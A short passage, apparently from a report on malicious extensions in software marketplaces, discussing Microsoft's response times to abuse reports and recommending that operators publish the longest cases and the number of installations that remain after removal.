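Microsoft says its marketplace team gives an initial response to reports within one business day. The team may respond without removing the extension, and a report sent on Friday evening could wait until Monday. Operators should include weekend hours when they estimate response time, because an installed extension can keep stealing data over the weekend.

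Medians are useful for comparing marketplaces, but the longest cases should appear beside them, because one extension that lasts a year can do more harm than many that last an hour. An operator that can count active installations should also publish how many remain 30 days after removal, which would show whether its notices and its ability to disable extensions work.
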